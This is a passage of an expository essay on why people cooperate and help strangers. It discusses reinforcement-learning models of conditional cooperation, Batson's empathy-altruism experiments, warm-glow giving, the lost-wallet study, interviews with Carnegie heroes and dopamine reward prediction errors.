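The students in these experiments could see the payoffs and work out what to do. A much simpler creature might behave similarly by repeating acts that turned out well. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) simulates players of this kind. Each player has an aspiration level *A*, the payoff above which she is satisfied. If her last payoff *r* was higher than *A*, she becomes more likely to repeat what she did, and if it was lower, she becomes less likely to.

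The size of the change depends on a stimulus,

*s* = tanh[*β*(*r* − *A*)],

where *β* measures how sensitive she is to payoffs, and the function tanh keeps *s* between −1 and 1. If *p* was her chance of cooperating, her new chance is as follows.

| Her last act | Satisfied (*s* is positive or zero) | Dissatisfied (*s* is negative) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* | *p* + *ps* |
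| **Defected** | *p* − *ps* | *p* − (1 − *p*)*s* |

In the simulations, each player played the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours at once, choosing the same act against all of them, and *r* was her average payoff. Mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5 and cooperating with a defector 0. Suppose a player has a *p* of 0.5, a *β* of 0.4 and an *A* of 0.5, and she and two of her neighbours cooperate. Her average payoff is (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4, or 1.5, which is 1 above her aspiration. The stimulus is tanh(0.4), or 0.38, and her chance of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38, or 0.69.

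The same calculation for other outcomes gives these chances of cooperating in the next round:

| Neighbours who cooperated | If she cooperated | If she defected |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Two** | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| **All four** | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The left-hand column shows conditional cooperation: the learner's chance of cooperating rises with the number of neighbours who cooperated, even though she knows only what she earned. Researchers have observed a "moody" variant in people playing prisoner's dilemmas on networks. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours cooperated, while those who have just defected ignore their neighbours' cooperation or become slightly less cooperative in response. The right-hand column shows why a simple learner would behave this way after defecting, since her defection earned more when more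 neighbours cooperated, which makes her more likely to repeat it. In the full simulations the decline among defectors was slight, probably because most of them were already unlikely to cooperate.

These players do not maximise anything. With an aspiration of 0.5, a player is satisfied with the 1 point she gets from mutual defection and will settle into it, although mutual cooperation would bring her 3. The model therefore supports the learning claim, but learning in it need not find the best available reward. Ezaki and colleagues reproduced both patterns well only when the aspiration level, *A*, lay between the payoff for being exploited and the payoff for mutual defection.

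### Fitting the model to people

Some of the same researchers compared this model with human behaviour in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017). Participants in groups of four played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game, either with the same partners throughout or with new ones every round. The researchers fitted four models to the 4,000 decisions: conditional cooperation, moody conditional cooperation, the aspiration model, and another reinforcement model in which each option builds up a score from the payoffs it has brought.

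Both reinforcement models fitted better than plain conditional cooperation in every comparison, after a penalty for extra parameters. They fitted about as well as the moody rule, though rather better when partners changed every round and worse in the public goods game with fixed partners.

The details are less favourable to the original explanation. The fitted aspiration level was below 10 yen, the lowest possible payoff, so in the model no outcome disappointed a player. Every action became more likely after a player took it, and a high payoff strengthened it more. Yet in the 2016 simulations, setting the aspiration level below every payoff had mostly destroyed the patterns the model was supposed to explain.

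The human pattern also differed from that in earlier experiments. With fixed partners, participants cooperated less after defecting, but even then they cooperated more, not less, if the others had cooperated. This looks like reciprocity, though Horita and colleagues report that simulations with their fitted reinforcement models produced similar patterns. Perhaps someone who defects once in a cooperative group still has a strong habit of cooperating, which would make defectors in such groups look as if they were responding to the others.

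### Why contributions fall

Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe two rival explanations for why contributions fall in public goods games. One is that selfish players gradually learn that contributing loses money, and the other is that conditional cooperators are disappointed by how little others give.

Under the second explanation, contributions can fall even if everyone understands the payoffs. Suppose each player gives 80 per cent of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If they all give 10 units in the first round, they give 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and only about 1.3 in the tenth, although their willingness to match others has not changed.

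In 2015 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Heinrich Nax and Stuart West compared these explanations by giving players different amounts of information. In the "black box" version, players did not know they were playing with other people. They put money into a box, which returned an amount that depended on what others had put in. These players could learn which contributions earned them more, but kindness, fairness or disappointment in others could not influence their choices. Across the versions, a rule of trying to improve one's own income explained players' decisions best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the experimenters made the consequences of contributing clearer.

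*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people moved towards the most profitable choice even when they were grouped with computer players that chose at random. The same happened in groups of twelve, and when players got back 0.8 of each unit they contributed, so that mistakes cost little. These results show that people can learn from payoffs under difficult conditions, but not that this is all they do once they know other people are involved.

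Which learning rule people follow is also unsettled. One candidate is directional learning, in which a player who gave more keeps increasing her contribution if she earned more, and starts reducing it if she didn't. When Horita and his co-authors fitted such a rule to their public goods data, it did worse than their four other models. They suggest that earlier studies favoured directional learning because of how those studies compared the rules.

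If conditional cooperators give less only because others disappoint them, their contributions should fall in step with what they expect others to give, and *The stability of conditional cooperation* argues that these expectations alone cannot explain the decline. But in 1988, James Andreoni unexpectedly restarted a public goods game after ten rounds, and contributions jumped back up in groups that had stayed together. Payoff-based learning cannot easily explain this, because players who had just learned that giving loses money had no reason to start again unless they hoped the others would now give too. Disappointment and payoff-based learning probably operate together, and their relative influence probably depends on how clear the payoffs are.

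### Learning from oneself and copying others

Players can also learn by watching their neighbours. In *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, Hou, She and colleagues (2025) model people on a network who sometimes copy successful neighbours and sometimes experiment. A player who experiments switches to the other action for a trial period, then switches back if it earned her less than before.

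In the model, what matters most is how long a player who tries a new strategy waits before judging the result. If a defector tries cooperating and checks her earnings at once, she sees only that she earns less. If she keeps cooperating, some of her neighbours may copy her, and she then benefits from their cooperation. When trials are long, players who experiment in this way favour cooperation. This is prudence in a literal sense, since the reward for cooperating goes to those who wait before judging it, but no player has to foresee that reward.

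Hou and colleagues compared the model's general behaviour with earlier human experiments, rather than fitting it to individual decisions. In one of these experiments, players switched spontaneously from cooperation to defection more often than the reverse, while in another they switched more often from defection to cooperation. The model can produce both patterns, as well as moody conditional cooperation. That makes it a candidate explanation, but it can produce many patterns because its trial lengths and rates of copying are adjustable. We would need to measure those quantities in people to know whether the model produces the pattern they show, and for the right reason.

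### Adding a social reward

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas*, fitted models to individuals. In Beijing, 127 adolescents aged 14 to 17 and 134 adults aged 18 to 30 played 120 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program they believed was another participant. Regardless of what the player did, the program cooperated 78 per cent of the time in half the rounds, and in the other half its rate switched between 20 and 80 per cent.

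Mutual cooperation paid 4 tokens each and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector got 6 and a lone cooperator nothing. In one model, players learn the value of each act from the tokens it brings. In another, they dislike inequality. In the model that fitted best, a player estimates the chance *p* that her partner will cooperate, and updates it at different rates after good and bad surprises. She also gets a bonus *ω* when both cooperate. Cooperating is then worth *p*(4 + *ω*) to her and defecting 4*p* + 2, so she leans towards cooperating when *p* × *ω* is more than 2. If she thinks her partner will cooperate 78 per cent of the time, the bonus has to be worth more than about 2.6 tokens for her to lean that way.

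Adolescents cooperated less than adults, mainly after their partner had cooperated. They expected no less cooperation from their partner than adults did, according to both the model's estimates and the ratings they gave every 15 rounds. Their *ω* was lower than adults'. It rose with age, but age accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation (a correlation of 0.20). Wu and colleagues conclude that adolescents find reciprocity less rewarding and put their own interests first.

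However, the bonus may not be a social reward. Participants thought they were playing a person who could retaliate, and did not know how many rounds there would be. Suppose a player cares only about tokens, and believes that defecting now will make her partner defect next time. Cooperating costs her 2 tokens in this round and saves her 4 in the next. The models compare only the payoffs of the current round, so any effect of this reasoning would be included in *ω*. One model did let a player's choices change what she expected of her partner, but it did not include planning ahead. Adults may therefore have a higher *ω* because they enjoy reciprocating, or because they care more about keeping their partner cooperating.

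### Separating learning from preference

When a learning model fits a player's choices, they change as if a certain quantity were strengthening them, but the player may not be trying to get that quantity. Someone who cooperates more after a good payoff may want more points, may have formed a habit, or may have concluded that her partner is decent and deserves the same in return. In *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* (Tamura and Morita, 2024), simulated learners cooperated more in larger groups, as people often do, but only because they could no longer distinguish the value of cooperating from that of not cooperating. The same behaviour in people could come from a concern for how many others benefit.

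An experimenter can test whether cooperation is a habit by changing what it will earn without giving players time to learn from the change. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, players stopped cooperating as soon as they knew a round was the last. A habit built up by past payoffs should have carried over into that round, so these players were looking ahead. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants, who had grown used to long games, did carry some of their cooperation into one-off games with strangers, which looks more like habit. Evidently people cooperate both out of habit and because they look ahead.

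To test whether a player cares about her partner, the experimenter could stop her choices from affecting what the partner earns, while keeping her own payoffs and the partner's behaviour the same. A player who learns only from her own points would play as before, but one who had been cooperating for her partner's sake would have no reason to continue. Wu and colleagues could also have told some participants that their partner was a program whose choices were fixed in advance, which would have removed both the fear of retaliation and any wish to reciprocate. Combining the two changes would let an experimenter estimate how much of *ω* is strategy and how much is a response to the partner's earnings.

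## Studies of helping strangers

An experimenter can test whether a player who gives a stranger $3 only wants a clear conscience by offering her a cheaper way to get one and seeing whether she stops giving. In this section, "reward" means a good feeling or relief from a bad one, and "altruism" means a desire for another's good for its own sake.

We already infer the motives of people we know from what they do when their circumstances change. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) gives the example of Suzie, who is suddenly attentive to Frank, a well-off colleague. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime, Suzie gets two tickets to the concert in the post from her father. If she then walks past Frank and invites John, Frank can be fairly sure that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

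Batson and Shaw apply the same reasoning to helping. The table lists four things a helper might ultimately want and, for each, whether anything other than helping would satisfy her.

| What she ultimately wants | Somebody else solves the problem | She can walk away | She has a good excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Praise or pride** | no | no | no |
| **To avoid blame or guilt** | yes | no | yes |
| **Relief from her own distress** | yes | yes | no |
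| **The other person's welfare** | yes | no | no |

A failed attempt to help may also satisfy someone who wants praise or to avoid blame, but it will not satisfy someone who wants the suffering to stop, whether for her own sake or the sufferer's.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy makes people desire another person's good for its own sake. He uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards somebody in need. He distinguishes it from personal distress, in which the observer feels upset or alarmed herself.

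The egoistic alternative is that empathy makes suffering unpleasant to watch, and people help in order to relieve their own discomfort. In 1981 Batson and colleagues tested this with 44 female students. Each watched what she believed was closed-circuit television of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while working on a task. Elaine was an actress on videotape. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant then suggested that the student watching might take Elaine's place.

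Half the students could go home if they refused. The others would have to watch Elaine through eight more trials. To vary empathy, the experimenters showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very unlike them. These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Leaving was easy | Leaving was hard |
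|---|---|---|
| **Low empathy** | 18% | 64% |
| **High empathy** | 91% | 82% |

The students with low empathy behaved as if they wanted relief from their own distress, since most of them helped only when they would otherwise have had to keep watching. Those with high empathy helped even when they could leave. With only eleven students in each condition, the difference between 91 and 82 per cent amounts to one student, while that between 18 and 91 per cent amounts to eight. Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments that used a different person in need and a different way of making it easy to leave.

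When researchers told students in a 1983 experiment that the shocks would be clearly painful, though not harmful, even those who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. Batson's hypothesis allows for this, because a student may want to spare Elaine but want even more to spare herself. However, this makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since any refusal to help can be explained the same way.

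A student who leaves may also go on thinking about Elaine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether anybody who walked away from their own mother in distress would expect to stop worrying about her. If students with high empathy expected Elaine to stay on their minds, they could expect relief only by helping, even though they were free to leave. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues led some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need, and others that they would remember her. Even among those who expected to forget, participants who felt empathy were more helpful than those who felt less. Expecting to forget offered them relief without helping, much as a pill for peace of mind would for the father buying life insurance, but most of them helped anyway.

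### Blame, guilt, praise and shared joy

People might also help because they fear what others will think of them, especially if they expect more blame for ignoring someone who arouses empathy. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues gave students two notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to make a friend. Some tried to imagine how Janet felt, while others read objectively and concentrated on her writing technique. The experimenters then asked the students how much time they would spend with her.

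For half the students, the experimenters kept the decision secret. The notes and replies went in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. The other students knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out if they refused. Empathy raised the average score for time offered by about the same amount in both conditions, from 0.67 to 1.71 in one and from 1.29 to 2.44 in the other. If empathy led students to help because they feared blame, it should have mattered much less when the decision was secret.

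Someone who could refuse in secret might still help to avoid feeling guilty. In experiments published in 1988, Batson and colleagues tested this by giving some participants an excuse not to help: they showed them that most people before them had declined. Participants with low empathy helped less when they had this excuse, while those with high empathy helped about as much with it as without it.

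The same series tested whether people help in order to feel proud. Participants expected a chance to save someone from electric shocks, but some then learned that he would not get any after all. If they had wanted to help in order to feel proud, this should have disappointed them. Those with high empathy were as pleased as if they had spared him themselves.

People might also help in order to share the other person's happiness afterwards. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes an experiment in which participants could help a young woman, but only some expected to hear whether her life had improved. Someone who wanted to share her joy would have little reason to help without hearing the outcome, but empathic participants helped just as readily when they expected no news. In two further experiments, participants learned how likely it was that a person in need had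 improved, then chose whether to hear an update. If those with high empathy wanted to share the person's joy, they should have been especially keen to hear the update when good news was likely, but they were not.

### Relief from sadness

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini was Batson's most persistent critic. In 1987 he and his colleagues argued that people who feel empathy become sad, and help because helping cheers them up. A student who walked away from Elaine would no longer see her suffer but would still be sad. The theory therefore predicts that students with high empathy will help even if they can leave, but not if something else cheers them up first or if they believe that helping cannot improve their mood.

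His team tested both predictions. In one experiment, they gave some participants unexpected money or praise after the participants had felt empathy for Elaine but before they decided whether to help her. In another, they gave participants a harmless pill and told some of them that it would temporarily keep their mood from changing. In both experiments, empathy no longer led these participants to help much more.

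Other researchers then got the opposite result. In 1988, David Schroeder and colleagues also used a pill that supposedly kept people's moods from changing, and found that it made little difference to how much empathic participants helped. In 1989, Batson's team told some participants that they would soon have an experience that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Those with high empathy helped about as much as others who expected no such experience. One explanation for the disagreement is that an unexpected payment or news about a drug distracts people from the person in need, so they feel less empathy when they decide whether to help. By 1997, Cialdini and his colleagues accepted that Batson's hypothesis had largely prevailed over the egoistic alternatives tested so far.

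### Merging self and other

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues then proposed another explanation in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. They argue that when we take another person's perspective, we come to see part of ourselves in them. If so, helping them is partly helping ourselves, and empathy is only an emotional sign of this "oneness".

In the first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They chose how much they would help if that person had just been evicted, from doing nothing to letting the person live with them free of charge. The students also rated their empathy for the person and their oneness with them. To rate oneness, they chose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and said how far they would use the word "we". Oneness correlated with help at 0.76, and empathy at 0.45. When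 the researchers considered both together, oneness uniquely accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in help, and empathy for less than half of one per cent. Two further studies, with 74 and 263 students, gave similar results for orphaned children and for someone who needed to make a phone call.

The students only imagined giving this help, and much of it was for people they already knew. A woman who says "we" about her sister may be expressing how much she loves her, and that love could explain the help even if she sees her sister as a separate person. In the same year, Batson and colleagues ran two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as flaws in Cialdini's method, and found that empathy still increased helping.

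The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that egoism needs a stronger kind of merging than these ratings can detect. If Sophia saves at thirty so that she will be comfortable at seventy, she is looking after herself, because she will still be the same person. A student who chooses overlapping circles does not necessarily believe she is the same person as her friend. Cialdini and colleagues agree that nobody confuses their own body with someone else's, and say that only "conceptual identities" merge. But if that means only that a student counts Elaine's pain as heavily as her own, merging makes the same prediction as strong concern for Elaine, which is that the student will take the shocks because they hurt Elaine more.

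### A larger replication

Most of these experiments were small. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues repeated the basic comparison with 680 people online, using an analysis they had registered in advance, and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. The link is therefore unlikely to be an accident of small samples, but the result doesn't show why empathic people help.

The replication also changed the interpretation of the earlier experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, McAuliffe's team found that asking people to imagine how somebody feels may add little or no empathy, whereas asking them to stay objective reduces it. The students who imagined Janet's feelings may therefore have reacted as people ordinarily do to a sad letter, while the other group felt less empathy than usual because they had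 been told to stay objective. If so, empathy of the kind Batson studied is fairly common, at least when someone's need is easy to see.

### Warm glow

Economists studied the same question by looking at donations. Around 1990 James Andreoni proposed that people get a "warm glow" from giving. In his model, a donor's utility can depend on what she has left for herself, the total the charity receives and the size of her own gift. A pure altruist cares about the size of her gift only because it affects the other two amounts, while a donor who gives only for the glow doesn't care about the charity's total.

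Suppose a woman with €100 gives €20 to a food bank that gets €80 from other people. The government then takes €10 from her in tax and gives it to the food bank. A pure altruist will reduce her gift to €10, because she then has €80 for herself and the food bank has €100, as before. Economists call this complete crowding out. If she gives for the warm glow of giving, paying the tax is no substitute for a gift. If she still gives a fifth of her remaining €90, she gives €18, so the €10 tax crowds out only €2 of her giving.

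In a 2017 experiment by Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie, each participant could give money to help a child whose home had burned down. The researchers varied how much the child would get anyway. Crowding out was nearly complete when that amount was small and less complete when it was large. We would expect this from people motivated by both concern for the child and the warm glow of giving, because extra help matters less to a child who already has plenty, while the glow stays the same. The researchers concluded that warm glow was weak and that concern for the child explained most of the giving.

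Philip Grossman and Heidi Crumpler (2008) studied giving that could not change how much a charity received. Participants could give to a charity of their choice, but the experimenters guaranteed it a fixed total, so every dollar a participant gave reduced the experimenters' contribution by a dollar. About 57 per cent still gave something, and the average gift was a fifth of the money they had. A pure altruist would have given nothing, unless she wanted to save the experimenters money.

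The results of crowding-out tests, which measure how much less people give when a charity already has money from another source, depend on what donors regard as their own gift. In 2005 Catherine Eckel and colleagues found almost complete crowding out when they told participants that the charity's starting money came from a tax on them, and almost none when they presented the money as already there. Perhaps the participants who knew about the tax cared only that the charity received the money. But they may also have felt that they had already given, and so got some of the warm glow of giving from the tax.

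Records of real donations are even harder to interpret. Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated in 2011 that each dollar of government grants to American charities reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Almost all of the fall happened because charities did less fundraising once they had the grant, so it is weak evidence of what donors want.

The model also doesn't define the glow. The utility people get from their own gifts could represent a pleasant feeling, and someone who gives only for that feeling is an egoist. It could equally represent a wish to do one's share or to keep a promise to God. Stephen Stich and his co-authors discuss another case, the desire to be the person who relieves a friend's suffering, which they consider hard to classify as either selfish or altruistic. This desire is partly about the friend, since it can't be satisfied unless the friend feels better, and partly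 about oneself.

The pleasure of giving may itself depend on concern for others. A donor who discovers that the food bank she gave to was a fraud will probably feel cheated, even though she enjoyed giving at the time. If she had wanted only the enjoyment, the discovery would spoil any future enjoyment but give her no reason to regret the gift. Her pleasure may instead come, as in Butler's account, from believing that she has achieved something she already wanted.

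### Lost wallets in forty countries

Participants in a laboratory know that they are being studied. Alain Cohn and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2019, in which their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities. According to The Economist, an assistant would walk into a bank, museum or police station, tell an employee that the wallet had been lying in the street outside, and leave in a hurry. Each wallet was a see-through card case containing business cards, a shopping list and a key, and some also contained $13.45 in local currency. The researchers counted how many employees e-mailed the supposed owner.

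Employees reported 51 per cent of the wallets with cash and 40 per cent of those without, and the rate was higher for wallets with cash in 38 of the 40 countries. If employees cared only about money, they would have reported fewer of these. Academic economists who tried to predict the results did not expect cash to raise the rate. The University of Michigan gives a rate of 72 per cent for wallets with a large sum, $94.15, but these were used only in the United States, Britain and Poland. In those three countries, the rates were 46 per cent with no money and 61 per cent with the smaller sum.

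Cohn and his co-authors explain the results by a mixture of altruism and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. Both motives should be stronger when there is more money, because the owner loses more and keeping it feels more like stealing. The key helps to separate the motives because it is valuable only to the owner. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to write when there was a key. Some employees therefore responded to the owner's loss, though they may have done so to avoid feeling guilty about it. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like theft if it held more money. The University of Zurich quotes Cohn as saying that people's image of themselves as honest matters more to them than a short-term gain, but an egoist can accept wanting to think well of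 oneself as a motive.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that the assistants may have prompted honesty by example, because they had apparently chosen not to keep the wallet themselves. This could raise reporting overall, but it doesn't easily explain why employees reported wallets with money more often, because the assistants set the same example either way. Fear of getting caught is a more serious possibility, since an employee might expect more trouble over a missing wallet containing $94 than over one with no money. Cohn's team found that security cameras, the presence of colleagues and local laws on lost property did not explain the pattern.

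Counting e-mails is also an imperfect measure of honesty. Many employees who did not write about a wallet without money had nothing to gain from keeping it and may have been busy or forgetful rather than dishonest. In 2023 Chinese researchers repeated the experiment in ten cities and checked what had happened to the wallets. Only about a quarter of the employees had sent an e-mail, but more than three quarters had kept the wallet safe for its owner. China's position near the bottom of Cohn's ranking may therefore reflect how people there use e-mail. This problem affects comparisons between countries much more than comparisons between wallets with and without money in the same country.

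### Interviews with heroes

An employee who reports a wallet gives up a few minutes and perhaps $94, but some people risk far more to help others. The Carnegie Hero Fund awards medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks with their lives to save others, generally excluding professional rescuers and people who save close relatives. In 2014 David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected published interviews with 51 recipients and asked 312 people to judge how each rescuer had decided to act. The raters did not know that the study was about heroism in general, but they could read each rescuer's account of the decision.

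They rated the decisions as overwhelmingly intuitive, about as intuitive as statements that Rand and Epstein had chosen as examples of acting on impulse. This held even for rescues where there had been time to think. Software that counted words associated with deliberation and self-restraint gave similar results. The rescuers' accounts are hard to reconcile with Rachlin's view that a woman who enters a burning building overcomes a preference for staying outside.

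However, the interviews took place after the rescue, usually with a journalist, and rescuers may say they acted without thinking because describing a brave decision would seem boastful. The sample also leaves out people who didn't attempt a rescue, whether they ran away on impulse or stayed outside after thinking it over, so we can't infer from it that intuition makes people more likely to attempt one. Rand's experiments on time pressure in money games, which were meant to test that kind of claim directly, have not replicated reliably.

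A rescuer who acts instantly is unlikely to be calculating how much praise she will get, but she may be trying to relieve her own horror, or she may have no goal at all. Batson and Shaw count a reflexive act as neither altruistic nor egoistic, however much good it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett that some helping comes from habits that were rewarded in the past, or from innate responses that natural selection favoured. If the rescuer acted from habit, past reward would explain why she ran in, as the learning claim says, even if she wanted nothing for herself.

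### Which kinds of egoism remain

Batson argues by elimination. He thinks that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, can account for his results. The experiments count strongly against the simplest versions of the motivational claim, on which people help only to stop watching someone suffer, to avoid other people's disapproval or to cheer themselves up.

Cialdini and colleagues object that Batson tested these motives one at a time and in different situations. A student who could easily leave Elaine might still have felt guilty, and a student who could refuse Janet in secret might still have been sad. Ruling out sadness in one experiment doesn't rule it out in another. An egoist who relies on this must suppose that a different selfish motive took over each time Batson removed one and produced much the same result, which is possible but would be an awkward coincidence. A single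 experiment could test this by combining secrecy, a good excuse, something else to look forward to and an assurance that the participant will soon forget the episode.

Even that experiment would not rule out fear of divine punishment. Fultz's sealed envelopes could hide a refusal from Janet and the professor, but not from an all-knowing God. Students who believed that God would punish them for refusing someone who aroused their empathy would help as much in secret as in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has tested this explanation systematically. Researchers should be able to test it by comparing religious participants with people who do not believe in such a God. If empathy makes the unbelievers just as helpful, fear of divine punishment can't be the whole explanation.

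Stich, Doris and Roedder examined Batson's experiments in detail in *Altruism*. Two of them later helped write the Stanford entry, which calls his research compelling but not conclusive. The entry's main remaining doubt is whether refuting egoism would establish altruism. A student might take Elaine's place because she ultimately wants to obey a moral principle or follow a cultural norm about people in pain. She would not be an egoist, but Elaine's welfare would not be her ultimate goal either. The entry holds that defenders of altruism have not begun to rule out the many norms that could have this effect.

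In 1995 Batson's team told participants about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for treatment, and offered them the chance to move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more. A third of those who had listened objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined how she felt. The empathic participants who moved her were not following a principle of fairness, because the move was unfair to the other children. But they could still have been following a norm of helping whoever they feel sorry for. To rule that out, we would need to find people who have no such norm and see whether empathy makes them help anyway.

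## Brain studies of reward in social and long-term choice

Batson's team could change what participants knew and what choices they had, but had to infer participants' motives from whether they helped. Neuroscientists have looked for further evidence in the brain by recording single cells in animals and by scanning people as they wait, cooperate and give. In this section, "reward" means the juice, money or praise that an animal or person receives, and "learning signal" means the reward prediction error.

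### The reward prediction error

For the diner, the error was simply the reward received minus the reward predicted. A fuller formula also includes changes in what the learner expects later:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now).

Here *r* is the reward that arrives now, *V*(now) is the total reward the learner was already predicting, and *V*(next) is the total it predicts a moment later. The symbol δ is now an error rather than the weight on the next round, as it was in the repeated games, and γ is the weight on what comes later.

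Suppose a monkey sees a light and gets 10 units of juice a moment later, and γ is 0.9. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so it predicts nothing until the light appears. On the first trial, it doesn't yet associate the light with juice, so the juice produces an error of +10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the light rises to 5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.9 × 5, or +4.5, and the juice produces an error of 10 − 5, or +5.

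| | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| **First trial** | 0 | +10 |
| **Second trial** | +4.5 | +5 |
| **After long training** | +9 | 0 |
| **After long training, no juice** | +9 | −10 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys behave much like this. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a light came on to get juice. Before training, most of the cells fired in a short burst after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice should have come. These responses occurred in 55 to 80 per cent of the cells, which responded in the same way to juice and to a piece of apple.

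Later experiments showed that dopamine cells can cause learning. A rat that already knows a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues in which rats did learn about such a second cue when the experimenters stimulated their dopamine cells.

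Schultz argues that this signal leads animals to maximise reward. Because predictions adjust to past rewards, rewards must keep improving to produce positive prediction errors. He adds that the mechanism may also make us restless and greedy.

The argument works best for choices that an animal makes many times. The 35-year-old worker will retire only once, but the term *V*(next) allows his saving to be reinforced long before then. If his annual pension statement forecasts a larger income than he expected, he gets a positive error on the day he opens it. This can happen only if he already values income in old age, and he cannot have learned that from being old.

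### What else dopamine might signal

Dudhabhate and Costa call the similarity between dopamine activity and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably moving towards a new theory that will either greatly improve the standard one or replace it.

One dispute is about the direction of learning. In the standard theory, an animal learns how much reward to expect after a cue. According to The Transmitter, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival theory in 2022 in which dopamine helps animals learn what causes what. In their theory, when a reward arrives, the animal looks back and learns which cues tended to come before it.

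Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the two theories on mice. Water followed an odour 75 per cent of the time, and the mice learned to lick in anticipation. Some then got extra water with no odour before it, while others got the same extra water after a different odour. The first group licked less at the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. The second group licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell less.

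The standard theory can explain this because mice that might get water at any moment already expect some before the odour comes, so the odour improves their prospects less. Qian and colleagues concluded that the rival theory could not account for their results, and a commentary in the same journal, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), agreed that the results supported the standard theory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the second group may have treated the two odours as equivalent. Every reward still followed an odour, and this could have protected what the mice had learned about the first odour.

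In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a tone and then gave them sugar water, with either one minute or ten minutes before the next tone. The mice with one-minute gaps needed 94 trials on average to learn the connection, and the mice with ten-minute gaps needed only about nine, so both groups took about the same total time. This is a problem for standard models, which can fit the result by giving the groups different learning rates but did not predict it. Burke and colleagues' explanation is that the mice learn by looking back from each reward to what came before it. If people learn in the same way, they might learn a lot about a colleague from a few widely spaced favours, which would help to explain why they need so much less experience than Barfuss and Meylahn's simulated learners.

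Other experiments suggest that dopamine signals more than reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that it also plays a part in what rats learn about events that bring no reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes a second kind of error in mice, which depends on how predictable the animal's own movement was and strengthens repeated actions regardless of their outcome. Mice could not learn to seek reward from this signal without the ordinary prediction error, but it could help preserve a habit that reward had established. Similarly, a traveller might keep tipping partly out of habit.

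Schultz accepts that dopamine cells do several things, including responding briefly to any noticeable event, but holds that the later part of their response signals errors in predicting reward. Even if he is right, a researcher who finds dopamine activity when people give money away would have to show that it came from this later part before treating it as a signal about reward.

### Brain activity and delayed rewards

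Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen caused by the activity of large numbers of nearby cells. Brain scans of people do not usually measure dopamine. Many studies of reward focus on the striatum, a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and on the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead.

In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 students as they chose between a smaller gift voucher sooner and a larger one later. The vouchers were worth between $5 and $40. Sometimes the sooner voucher was available that day, and sometimes both were weeks away. The striatum and medial prefrontal cortex were more active when one voucher was available that day. Lateral prefrontal areas were active whatever the delays. When students turned down an immediate voucher for a later one, these lateral areas were more active relative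 to the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one, which would produce something like quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

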